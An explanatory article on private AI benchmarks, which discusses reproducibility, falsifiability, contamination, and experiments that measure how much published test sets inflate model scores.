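# Private AI Benchmarks and Scientific Reproducibility

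## What private benchmarks withhold and what reproducibility requires

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which researchers and companies use to measure and compare models. Classic benchmarks, such as GLUE for language understanding and MMLU for exam questions, were fully public, so anyone could download the tasks, run a model and check a published score. Many newer benchmarks are private, meaning that their makers withhold all or most of the scored tasks. They do this because today's models learn from text gathered across the internet, and a model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability being tested. Outsiders, however, can no longer check the score in the usual way, and some critics conclude that nobody could ever refute a claim based on such a score.

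### How a score comes about

Zapier, a company whose software links other companies' applications, built AutomationBench to find out whether AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) can do office work. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs benchmarks on new models and publishes the results, has its own version, and its methodology page sets out the procedure. The agent receives a task in a simulated office with imitations of products such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. It has up to 50 turns in which to find the right programming interfaces and call them. A program then inspects the state of the simulated office. Some of its checks are objectives, which the agent had to bring about. Others are guardrails, things that were in order at the start and that the agent must not break. The score $s_i$ on task $i$ is zero if the agent broke any guardrail, and otherwise

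$$s_i = \frac{\text{objectives completed}}{\text{objectives set}}$$

The benchmark score is the plain average of $s_i$ over 657 tasks.

A harness is the software that gives tasks to a model, supplies its tools and scores its answers. Changing its settings can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the time limit in the grading step of its harness for SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, from 60 to 300 seconds because the shorter limit was failing code that was correct but slow. It then graded the models again.

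A program can check whether an email was sent but cannot easily judge a business memo, so benchmark makers often use other language models to grade work like memos. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three models from three different developers to reach each verdict on AA-Briefcase, its benchmark of long office projects. This is meant to reduce the advantage a model might get from a grader of its own family. Repetition also matters because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, averaged over the repeats.

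Many headline numbers are averages of averages. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine benchmarks with fixed weights. Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 53 on version 4.3 of the index. The model scored 57 on version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on October 27. The model's name and setting were the same, but the tasks and weights had changed, so the four-point increase is not evidence of progress. Interpreting a score requires knowing the version of the tasks, the harness and the scoring rule that produced it.

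### How published tasks reach training data

Contamination is the presence of test tasks, their answers or close variants in a model's training data. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues describe two routes. The obvious one is the web, where a developer who collects most of the internet for training also collects published benchmarks, perhaps without meaning to. As a symptom, they cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and none of ten recent ones.

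Questions can also leak through testing itself, even when the benchmark is secret. To test a commercial model, the tester has to send it every question in full through the developer's interface, and the developer may log them. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, the American college entrance test, whose takers leave with only what they can remember. Developers can also receive the answer key when their models are used as graders. When Artificial Analysis grades Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of expert-written questions, its prompt gives the question and the correct answer to the grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In August 2026 the firm made the same model the grader of AA-Omniscience, most of whose questions are secret. Whether anything leaks depends on what the developer keeps and how it uses it, and outsiders cannot observe either.

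A developer can also overfit to a public benchmark without training on any of its items, by studying the tasks and preparing the model for that narrow type of problem. Hidden tasks make this harder too. Kaggle's machine-learning competitions have long used this approach. Entrants get feedback from a public leaderboard while they build, and a hidden test set decides the final ranking.

### Content and design

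"Private" can cover different things, and the rest of the dispute depends on a distinction Truong and colleagues propose between benchmark content and benchmark design. Content is the test material: the questions or prompts, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether an output matches the key, and the procedure for combining item scores into one number. Design is what the benchmark is meant to measure (psychologists call this the construct) and the evidence that the scores do measure it.

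A benchmark's maker can choose separately whether to publish its content and its design. Stanford's HELM makes both public. Truong and colleagues classify SEAL, the leaderboards of the data company Scale AI, as private in both respects, because its datasets are undisclosed and only broad task categories are public. Their example of a mixed approach is the SAT. The College Board keeps the live questions confidential but publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Truong and colleagues recommend that makers of AI benchmarks likewise hide the content to protect the score and publish the design so that others can judge what the score is worth. They note that without the design, a reader could mistake a benchmark that mostly measures something narrow, such as writing code, for a test of general intelligence.

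The recommendation is sensible, but the distinction between content and design is not always clear. Truong and colleagues count the scoring rule as content and would keep scoring thresholds hidden, yet they also list scoring criteria among the parts of the design that should be open. Artificial Analysis hides the 657 tasks of AutomationBench but publishes the scoring rule, which suggests that the rule need not be hidden along with the tasks. A harder problem is that a published design describes what the tasks should be like, but only someone who has read them can tell whether they match that description. Even the SAT, the model case, does not rely on published documents alone, since outside psychometricians monitor how its items perform.

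### Degrees of secrecy

The most open benchmarks are published in full. One example is Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal.

Some benchmark makers publish the questions but withhold the answers. CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, entered the Intelligence Index on these terms. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 of the index on September 4, it counted CritPt's solutions among the held-out data. Withholding the solutions stops a model from memorising the official answers, but it doesn't stop anyone from solving the problems and training a model on the results. According to the version 5 announcement, the index now uses a private subset of 40 questions from the revised CritPt.

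Benchmark developers also commonly publish some questions and hold out the rest. The public questions show what the benchmark is like, and models are scored on the held-out set. AA-Omniscience, which tests factual recall and how often a model invents an answer, has a public sample. In the benchmark's latest revision, Artificial Analysis removed the public questions from the 3,000 that it scores.

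FrontierCode 2.0 is among the more closed benchmarks. The AI company Cognition wrote its 132 programming tasks, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists the benchmark as a private dataset. The tasks are secret, although the agent works on real open-source projects whose code anyone can read. The grade depends on whether a maintainer of the project would accept the agent's change.

Some benchmarks rely on new questions as well as, or instead of, secret ones. Truong and colleagues mention tests that generate new questions from templates for each run. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025) describes LiveBench as drawing its questions from recent sources and updating them monthly.

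The Intelligence Index gives some idea of how common secrecy has become. Version 4.2 put 40% of its weight on held-out material, double the share in version 4.1. Version 4.3, later in September 2026, raised the share to 45%, according to the firm's table (AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience at 15% each, CritPt at 10% and AutomationBench at 5%). Version 5 raised it to 60%, so the share tripled in under two months. The firm's stated reason was to keep developers from gaming the tests. These weights are one firm's choice, and the share counts hidden questions and hidden answers together. The split is closer by number of benchmarks, with five of the nine in version 5 private to some degree and four public.

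### Reproduction and replication

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society of computer scientists, considers a result reproducible if an independent team can obtain it using the original authors' code and data. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) draws two conditions from this: the public must have access to the materials, and a third party must verify the outcome. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine similarly defined reproducibility in their 2019 report as obtaining consistent results with the same data, code and methods. They reserved the term "replicability" for separate studies of the same question that collect their own data.

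Reproducing a benchmark result means that an independent team runs the same model with the original tasks, harness and scoring rule and gets the reported score. Replicating it means that the team writes new tasks for the same ability and checks whether the claim about the model still holds.

The usage of "reproducibility" and "replication" is not settled, and some fields swap their meanings. Even a single paper can mix the two. Hicsonmez and colleagues report a study by Raff, who tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the authors' code. He counted an attempt as successful if at least 75% of the paper's claims held up. He succeeded with 63.5% of the papers, and with 85% when the original authors helped. Hicsonmez and colleagues discuss this under reproducibility but call the successful papers "replicated". Raff's work is closer to replication as the National Academies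 define it, because he wrote new code, though he did not run wholly new studies.

A private benchmark fails the condition of public access, but it could still satisfy the ACM's question as worded. Its maker could give the tasks to one independent team under a confidentiality agreement, and that team could reproduce the score. Secrecy therefore limits who can attempt a reproduction without ruling it out, and everyone else would have to trust the team.

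Openness does not guarantee reproduction, either. Language models give varying answers to the same prompt, and Hicsonmez and colleagues complain that not all authors average over several runs and report the spread. The models used for grading can also be withdrawn. In the first half of 2026, Artificial Analysis had to replace the grader of AA-Omniscience because Google had deprecated the model. Once that model was gone, even a team with every question could not rerun the old grading. Public research often falls short of full reproducibility too, which matters when judging private benchmarks by that standard. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of accepted papers with public code at five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences fell in 2025.

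A second team that replicates a result by writing its own tasks doesn't need the first team's secret ones, but it must know in some detail what ability the first team meant to measure, how it chose tasks and how it scored them. If a benchmark's content is private but its design is public, anyone with the money and expertise to build another benchmark can still try to replicate the result. If the design is secret too, an outsider who gets a different result cannot tell whether the first result was wrong or the two benchmarks measured different things.

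### Three claims in one number

Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra, in its strongest setting, scored 68.5% on the held-out tasks of AutomationBench. Anyone who concludes from this score that Astra can automate about two thirds of office workflows is making three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The score claim is that Astra obtained 68.5% on those 657 tasks, in version 1.0.6 of the benchmark, under that harness and that rule. This modest claim about a past event would be false if the harness had a bug or somebody had misreported the result. Reproducing the result is the direct test of the claim. The secrecy of the tasks matters most here, because only a team that gets the tasks from Zapier or Artificial Analysis can run that test.

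The measurement claim is that the score reflects the ability to complete business workflows. In the same runs, Astra met every objective without breaking a guardrail on only 41.6% of the tasks. The higher figure includes credit for partly finished work. Both figures are correct, but an employer who counts a half-processed invoice as unprocessed will want the lower one. Outsiders can raise this objection because Artificial Analysis published the scoring rule and both results. They would have to see the tasks to know whether any contain errors or whether most of the objectives are trivial.

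Chance enters at this point as well. Astra's 68.5% put it 1.8 points ahead of Grok 4.6, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, with a single run per task. If the 657 tasks are a random draw from all tasks of the sort, the standard error of Astra's score could be as large as

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.685 \times 0.315}{657}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 points. (Both models faced the same tasks, which usually makes the difference between them somewhat more certain than this suggests.) That Astra scored higher is a matter of record. That it is better at this kind of work does not follow from a gap of that size.

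The extrapolation claim is that a company will see about the same success rate when it gives Astra its own workflows. The benchmark uses simulated applications, its tasks come from six business domains, and every task has objectives that a program can check. Real offices have exceptions that nobody wrote down. Artificial Analysis itself cautions that its index "may not apply directly to every use case". A trial in actual workplaces would provide evidence for or against this claim. If Zapier published all 657 tasks, anyone could test the score claim and experts could examine the measurement claim, but a company would learn little about how well Astra would handle its invoices.

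## Whether unpublished tasks make a claim unfalsifiable

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934, in English 1959) that a statement belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" qualifies, because one black swan would refute it. Popper also asked that other people be able to repeat the test, since an effect that nobody can reproduce may be a coincidence. He accepted that a theory's defenders may add an assumption to explain a failed prediction, but only if that assumption can also be tested.

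Critics of private benchmarks can appeal to all of this. Suppose that a team outside Zapier doubts what GPT-6 Astra's 68.5% on AutomationBench says about office work. The team can't get the 657 tasks, so it writes 200 of its own from the published description, applies the same scoring rule and finds that Astra scores 50%. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap. If both sets were random draws from one pool of office tasks, the standard error of the difference would be at most about

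$$\sqrt{\frac{0.685 \times 0.315}{657} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.040$$

or 4 points, and the gap is 18.5 points. Zapier could still answer that the outsiders' tasks were harder, or that they tested something else. The prediction that the two scores would agree rested on the claim about Astra and also on the assumption that the two sets of tasks were comparable. Its failure shows only that at least one of the two is false.

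Every science has this problem, because testing any hypothesis requires some background assumptions. But when the tasks are public, anyone can test the reply "your tasks are different". For example, a third team could shuffle together 50 tasks from each set and ask office workers how hard each one is. If the tasks are secret, only the owner can do this, so the owner decides whether a contrary result counts. This is a serious objection even if the owner is honest.

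M-GATE, a language proficiency test from the language-services company RWS, includes a grammar task in 30 languages in which a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. Linguists wrote the sentences, kept those that at least two models on a fixed panel misjudged, and then selected the hardest (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, *M-GATE*, 2026). The best of 53 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same model scored 0.94 on sentences that linguists had written and validated but not selected for difficulty. An outside team that followed the same procedure with a different panel of models could plausibly get a very different score. Without the hidden sentences, nobody could tell whether that score contradicted the original.

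### What an outsider can refute

Only a rerun on the original tasks tests the score claim directly, and outsiders don't have those tasks, so they can do almost nothing to check it. They might notice published figures that don't add up, but they wouldn't detect a false number that was plausible.

Outsiders can do more about the measurement claim, particularly if they test many models. Suppose they run ten models on their new office tasks and all ten score about 18 points lower than on AutomationBench. Harder tasks would explain that. If instead Astra falls from first place to sixth while the other nine keep their order, difficulty alone is a weak explanation. Zapier would have to name some ability that its tasks require and the new ones don't, and the outsiders could then write tasks for that ability. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley,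 Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a precedent for comparing ranks, in which other researchers tested models for ImageNet, a public image-recognition benchmark, on new images. The models' order stayed remarkably consistent, even though the old test had been reused for years. The only data this comparison needs from the old test are the models' published scores.

Each time a benchmark's owner replies "your tasks are different", the owner's claim also becomes narrower. If Zapier says that AutomationBench doesn't measure performance on ordinary invoices and calendars written by outsiders, then the 68.5% no longer describes office work in general. Popper held that a theory has more content the more it rules out. "Astra does well on our tasks, whatever they are" rules out very little and is of no use to an employer. Burkert and colleagues narrow their own claim this way in print, warning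 that their grammar scores are relative and don't estimate how a model handles ordinary text. Anybody could refute the broader claim, that current models cannot recognise grammatical errors, with sentences of their own, and the 0.94 on unselected sentences already refutes it.

Errors in individual tasks are the hardest for outsiders to find. If educated speakers accept some of the sentences that M-GATE labels ungrammatical, models lose points for correct answers. An outside team that wrote better sentences would get different scores but would not know why. Burkert and colleagues say that some of the judgments could be contested because dialects of Quechua and Guarani vary, and that they relied on the standard for each variety and on their linguists' cross-checks.

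Keeping the tasks secret hardly affects the extrapolation claim, because a company can test it by giving Astra its own invoices for a month. If Astra does badly, the benchmark's owner can't object that the company's tasks were different, because the claim was about tasks outside the benchmark.

A claim is refutable if some possible observation would show it to be false, and all three claims remain refutable when the tasks are secret. But secrecy means that only people with access to the tasks can test the score claim and the part of the measurement claim that depends on what the individual tasks are like. Critics who call private benchmark results unfalsifiable are therefore confusing whether a claim can be refuted with whether anyone who wants to can test it.

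Restricted access is not unusual in science. Few physicists can use a large particle accelerator, but its results still count as science. Cost and expertise keep most people away from an accelerator, whereas the owner of a private benchmark chooses who may check it and can refuse anyone who seems likely to find fault. If the owner admits nobody, the score claim is refutable in principle but is never tested. Popper gave theories credit for surviving attempts to refute them, so he would have given such a claim none. I would not count it as established either. The right description is "untested", which is a weaker charge than "unfalsifiable" but still damaging.

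### Three substitutes for rerunning the test

Researchers who defend hidden tests mostly concede that outsiders cannot rerun them. They disagree about what should take the place of the rerun.

Sculley and colleagues, most of whom work for Google-owned Kaggle, choose robustness against leaks over reproducibility where the two conflict. They would treat a test as leaked once anyone shares it online or sends it over a network to a model. By that rule, no fixed, published test is safe, so they want a procedure that organisers can repeat with new material instead. In the Konwinski Prize, for example, the organisers freeze the submitted models for three months and then test them on software problems that GitHub users reported in the meantime. Entrants commit to their models before the test exists, which exposes their claims to the kind of risk Popper wanted for theories.

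However, repeating the procedure does not check the previous round's result, and Sculley and colleagues admit that results on private holdout sets "are not reproducible by researchers". Their rule is also hard to apply to commercial models. Kaggle can run submitted models on an isolated server, but a developer that won't hand over its model has to receive the tasks over a network, and under the rule those tasks can then be used only once.

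Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content secret and publishing its design, which helps outsiders assess the measurement claim. They discuss the Face Recognition Vendor Test, run by the US standards institute NIST, which publishes its protocols and detailed results but keeps its face images secret, often even after an evaluation ends. All vendors are tested on the same data in the same environment. Readers still have to trust NIST that a vendor really got its score, and Truong and colleagues attribute the high trust in NIST to its being a neutral government body. A company that sells evaluations could copy the protocol without gaining that trust.

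Burkert and colleagues claim to have kept reproducibility "in the sense that matters here". They published the exact prompts and the procedures for writing and selecting items, and they release ten to twenty grammar examples per language that were never part of the live test. They argue that an independent team could build a comparable set. In the National Academies' terms, this is replicability. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't rerun the exact items to confirm a score.

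They also argue that readers can trust the scores without seeing the items, because they validated the language models that grade M-GATE's translation task. In that task, a model translates an English sentence into another language and back. Three professional linguists rated 300 of these round trips without seeing the grades, and the correlation between their average rating and the models' average grade was 0.78. This is good evidence about the translation scores, but not about the grammar scores, which depend on answer keys that outsiders have not seen.

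Advocates of full openness have an answer to each position. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical works, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues report the view that checking a score requires the original evaluation code and every detail of the set-up, because small changes in prompts or formatting can alter the result. A written design of the kind Truong and colleagues recommend will leave out some of those details. M-GATE's promise that others could build a comparable set has a similar weakness, because the two sides would dispute whether the new set was comparable. When a competition never uses the same test twice, outsiders may never find an error in one round unless the organisers publish the test after scoring.

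These criticisms are fair, but full openness also has a weakness. If a model trained on the published answers, every team that reruns the benchmark will get the same inflated score, so the result will be reproducible but wrong about the model's ability. Publishing the tasks makes the score itself more certain, but can make it less certain that the score reflects ability. Which effect matters more depends on how much publication inflates scores, which experiments would have to measure.

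### The dispute over Google's breast-screening system

*Nature* printed a similar argument in 2020. Earlier that year, a Google team had reported in the journal that its AI system for breast-cancer screening outperformed radiologists in some settings. The team did not release its training code, which it said had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware". It also could not publish the two large sets of patient data it had used under licence.

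In *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) objected that nobody could check whether the Google team's result was right, though they did not claim it was wrong. The Google team considered its written description detailed enough for replication, but the description gave no learning rate for two of the system's three component networks. It also omitted the settings for the random alterations made to the training images, which can change a model's performance considerably. Haibe-Kains and colleagues thought the missing material turned a scientific publication into "a promotion of a closed technology".

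In their reply, McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2020) defended the decision not to make the data public. They wrote that wide release changes the balance of risks and benefits for patients, and that institutions therefore rarely make large sets of breast images with known outcomes openly available.

Haibe-Kains and colleagues, though strong advocates of openness, had already allowed for datasets that can't be public. They asked that, at a minimum, highly trained independent investigators be able to see the data and verify the analysis. They made no such allowance for code, and said that privacy concerns about data should not distract from the duty to release code. Applied to benchmarks, their position would let an owner withhold the tasks if outside investigators could examine them, but the harness would have to be public.

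The comparison is limited because hospitals withhold scans to protect patients, while benchmark owners withhold tasks to protect the measurement. The owners therefore have a better scientific reason for secrecy but a weaker ethical one. They can also admit an investigator more easily, since no patient has to consent.

### How open ordinary research is

It would be unfair to hold private benchmarks to a standard that published research doesn't meet. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, used a language model to look for working code links in 55,377 papers from five leading conferences. Their counts, divided by the number of accepted papers, give a more mixed picture than the general decline they report for 2025:

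| Conference | Papers with training code, previous edition | 2025 | Papers with training or test code, previous edition | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 43.2% | 38.7% | 46.2% | 44.1% |
| ICCV (previous edition 2023) | 46.0% | 35.0% | 47.9% | 41.0% |
| ICLR | 48.6% | 45.2% | 52.2% | 51.3% |
| ICML | 40.2% | 39.4% | 43.7% | 44.5% |
| NeurIPS | 47.1% | 36.4% | 50.9% | 49.3% |

Training code became rarer at every conference, though only slightly at ICML. Code of any kind clearly declined at ICCV, barely changed at ICLR and rose a little at ICML. The NeurIPS figures need particular caution because the team failed to copy 2,067 of the supposed code repositories from 2025, compared with 858 from 2024. Some of those links may never have led to the paper's own code.

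Over the longer term, though, AI research has become more open. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, examined 56,800 papers from a partly different group of five conferences. Among the empirical papers, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, and the share that relied on private datasets fell from 32% to 9%. Their figures probably differ from those of Hicsonmez and colleagues partly because they counted what papers documented, whereas Hicsonmez and colleagues tried to fetch the code.

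Coakley and colleagues also estimate that 64% of the 2024 papers were reproducible, but this is a projection from an earlier study in which researchers reproduced 6 of 7 papers with code and data and 5 of 15 with data alone. Those 22 papers are a small sample for a claim about a whole field. The evidence that open data has become more common is much stronger, so private benchmarks have spread while the research around them was becoming more open.

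In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reproduce 255 papers from their written descriptions and succeeded with 63.5% of them. The papers dated from 1984 to 2017, and neither the year of publication nor the release of the original code made a detectable difference to his success rate. He succeeded more often when papers were readable, settings were fully stated and authors answered his emails. He chose papers that interested him, and he was lenient about claims of speed, counting a reported 700-fold speedup as confirmed if he measured a 300-fold one.

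Raff's failure to replicate 93 papers does not show that those papers were wrong. Their authors could say he had built something different, just as a benchmark owner can say that outsiders' tasks differ from the private ones. He succeeded more often when authors helped him, which suggests that this objection would sometimes be right. In public research, a third party can settle the matter by reading the code. Raff's results give some support to the idea that a good description matters more for replication than the original materials do. But he was rebuilding algorithms, which are easier to specify in words than the difficulty of a test question.

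Conference rules do little to enforce openness. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, NeurIPS, ICLR, CVPR and ICCV encourage authors to submit code and invite, but do not require, reviewers to read it. ICML says it considers whether code is available, but lets reviewers ignore the supplementary material. VLDB, a database conference, requires code. These rules concern code, and none of them bars results from a hidden test set.

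Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors submit experiment logs and model outputs so that a reviewer can recompute the reported numbers. They would make an exception for authors who used a server with a hidden test, if reviewers accepted the justification. They also report from experience that hidden tests can conceal sloppy practice by entrants as well as by owners. Some authors raise their score on a hidden test with extra processing that the paper barely mentions, while the plain version of the method is fully reproducible on a public dataset.

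Even a public benchmark's scores can become impossible to reproduce. Many leading models run only on their developers' servers, and once a developer withdraws such a model, outsiders can't repeat its test even if they have every task. They can still check the tasks for errors, and they can regrade the model's answers if somebody saved them. Models whose weights anyone can download don't have this problem. Outsiders can reproduce the other models' scores on a private test only if its owner publishes the tasks while those models are still available.

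## Experiments on how much published tests inflate scores

To find out how much a published test flatters a model, researchers compare the model's score on it with its score on an equivalent test that the model cannot have seen. The difficulty is in "equivalent". Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the difference between two such scores into three parts. Let $a_S$ be the model's accuracy on the old test $S$, and $a_{S'}$ its accuracy on the new test $S'$. Let $a_D$ and $a_{D'}$ be the accuracies it would have on the whole pools of questions that the two tests sample. Then

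$$a_S - a_{S'} = \underbrace{(a_S - a_D)}_{\text{inflation}} + \underbrace{(a_D - a_{D'})}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{(a_{D'} - a_{S'})}_{\text{chance}}$$

Inflation is how much better the model does on the published questions than on others of the same kind. The difficulty term is positive if the new pool is harder, and the last term is luck in which new questions were drawn. Only inflation is a reason to keep a test secret, so a study's value depends mostly on how well it can rule out the other two.

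### Fresh copies of old tests

GSM8k, which OpenAI published in 2021, is a set of 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems. By mid-2024 the best models scored above 95% on it, and many people suspected that the models' training data had included the questions. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had human annotators write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, and kept them private.

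The GSM1k team put most of its effort into matching the difficulty of GSM8k. Annotators wrote problems with the same spread of solution steps. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team threw out those where the two answers disagreed. The team also matched the size of the answers, because models do worse with large numbers. When people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

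The worst models lost up to 8 points on the new problems, according to the paper's current version, though later work often quotes 13. Almost every size and release of Phi and Mistral did worse on them, while the Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems, so its old score was inflated but partly reflected real ability.

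Memorisation explains only some of this inflation. A model that has seen a text in training tends to assign it a higher probability, so Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the GSM8k questions. This probability correlated only weakly with the size of the model's drop in score (a rank correlation of 0.36). One of the most inflated models, a version of Mistral trained for mathematics, gave the questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models' scores barely dropped, even though their developers had found a few GSM8k problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers collected training data resembling the benchmark, or picked the version of their model that scored best on it. Hiding the tasks does little to stop developers collecting similar data if the test's maker publishes a good description of it, and it stops them picking the best-scoring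 version only if they can't get scores on demand.

To explain why the frontier models' scores did not drop, Zhang and colleagues lean towards the view that a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic whether or not it has seen the answers. Their evidence is that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of inflation, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data of that model alone. A model that can solve 95% of easy problems also has very little room for its score to be inflated. GSM1k is good evidence about grade-school arithmetic in 2024, but much weaker evidence about tasks that the best models still mostly fail.

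SWE-bench, a newer test, uses harder tasks. It gives an agent a real problem report from an open-source project and runs the project's tests on the agent's fix. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) repeats this with recent reports. The best agent solved 19.25% of the new tasks, compared with 43.2% on SWE-bench. This 24-point gap is three times the largest in GSM1k, but there was no comparable check that the old and new tasks were equally hard. A better comparison is within the new set, where the best agent solved 22.96% of problems from projects that SWE-bench had used and 18.89% of those from other projects, although the other projects were generally smaller and simpler. Since all these problems were recent, leaked answers are unlikely to explain this difference of only 4 points. More plausibly, the models had learned more of the code from the projects SWE-bench had used.

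### Public and hidden parts of one benchmark

A benchmark's maker can avoid the difficulty problem by writing all the tasks at once, splitting them at random and publishing one part. Google did this with FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a model's long answers stick to a document supplied with the question. It has 860 public and 859 hidden tasks. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, give separate scores for both parts from three judge models. Averaged over the judges, they come to:

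| Model | Public (%) | Hidden (%) | Hidden minus public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 82.9 | 84.3 | +1.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.3 | 82.5 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.9 | 79.2 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.9 | 76.9 | −5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 79.4 | +1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 77.5 | 70.9 | −6.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.3 | 71.7 | +1.4 |
| o1-mini | 60.9 | 63.1 | +2.2 |
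| o1-preview | 61.1 | 62.2 | +1.1 |

These scores are from the launch. The documents came from the web, but the requests were new, so no model could have learned the answers to them. The last column therefore shows the gap without contamination. Five of the nine models did better on the hidden part. Claude 3.5 Haiku did almost 7 points worse, a difference of more than three standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The cause is unclear. Someone who saw that row two years later would probably take it as proof that Haiku had trained on the public tasks.

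A split like this becomes informative once developers have had time to train on the public part. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 newer models on an enlarged FACTS suite, still with public and private sets. But its main results average the two sets into one accuracy score, so readers can't see whether a gap has opened between them. The paper also used improved judges, so its scores can't be compared directly with the launch scores.

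SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, looks at first like much stronger evidence. OpenAI had encouraged people to switch to it after auditing the older SWE-bench Verified. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divide its 1,865 tasks into three sets:

- 731 public tasks from 11 open-source projects, whose licences the team hoped would deter companies from training on the code
- 276 commercial tasks from the private code of 18 start-ups
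- 858 held-out tasks that mirror the public ones but come from 12 other projects

GPT-5 at its high setting solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Public coding scores would be nearly worthless if inflation explained all of the difference.

Publication almost certainly doesn't explain the whole 26-point gap between GPT-5's public and commercial scores. Start-up code differs from open-source code, and Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company codebases. The test conditions may also have differed. In an earlier comparison, Scale AI reported scores of 23.1% and 14.9% for GPT-5, a gap of only 8 points, and nearly all of the change since then is in the public score. A higher reasoning setting is unlikely to explain that change, since moving from medium to high gained GPT-5 less than one point on the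 commercial tasks. The paper states a limit of 50 turns per task, whereas Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard allows 250 turns with no cost limit. If the public tasks were run under looser limits than the commercial ones, some of the gap comes from the test setup.

The held-out set would make a much better comparison, because its tasks come from the same sort of project as the public ones. The team is saving it for this purpose, and the paper reports no scores on it. According to OpenAI, the pass rate of frontier models on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Running the same models on the held-out tasks would give a good idea of how much of that rise is real, but only Scale AI, or someone it gives access to, can do that.

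### Training on the test on purpose

A third kind of experiment doesn't have to guess whether a model has seen the test. Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, took BART, T5 and GPT-2, old models with fewer than 250 million parameters, and trained them directly on the test sets of HELM-lite, a ten-part version of Stanford's public benchmark. One BART model with 69 million parameters trained on nine parts and never saw the tenth. Some of its scores, next to the best on the official leaderboard in May 2025:

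| Part of HELM-lite | Best listed model (%) | Cheating BART (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 80.9 | 88.5 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 95.6 | 98.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| LegalBench (law) | 75.7 | 99.5 |
| OpenBookQA (science, unseen) | 97.2 | 0.0 |

The model beat the best listed model on all nine parts it had seen. Its unweighted average over all ten parts, including the zero, is 83.7%, while a hypothetical model with the best listed score on every part would average 76.7%.

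This experiment shows that a model useless for anything else can game a public benchmark with few resources. It doesn't show that anybody does this, and Hasan and colleagues call their set-up a worst case. A single unseen test is enough to expose the cheating.

Contamination in a normal training run is subtler. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a French team's language models, including a deliberately contaminated version called Garlic. The team continued training it on ordinary data mixed with benchmark test sets, which made up as much as 75% of the mix. At the higher proportions, the model went through the test questions several hundred times.

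Training on the test sets raised Garlic's scores less than one might expect. On MMLU, the version with 8 billion parameters scored 64.9%, compared with 52.0% without that training. It matched Qwen-2-7B, a competitor of similar size, on the average of all the benchmarks only when test data made up 16% of the mix. Godey and colleagues think that the ordinary data kept the model from memorising everything. The 24-billion model gained more, going from 52.2% to 79.8% on MMLU. Garlic's writing got somewhat worse, losing about half a point each for coherence, style and originality in a judge model's ratings, but it did not collapse like the cheating BART.

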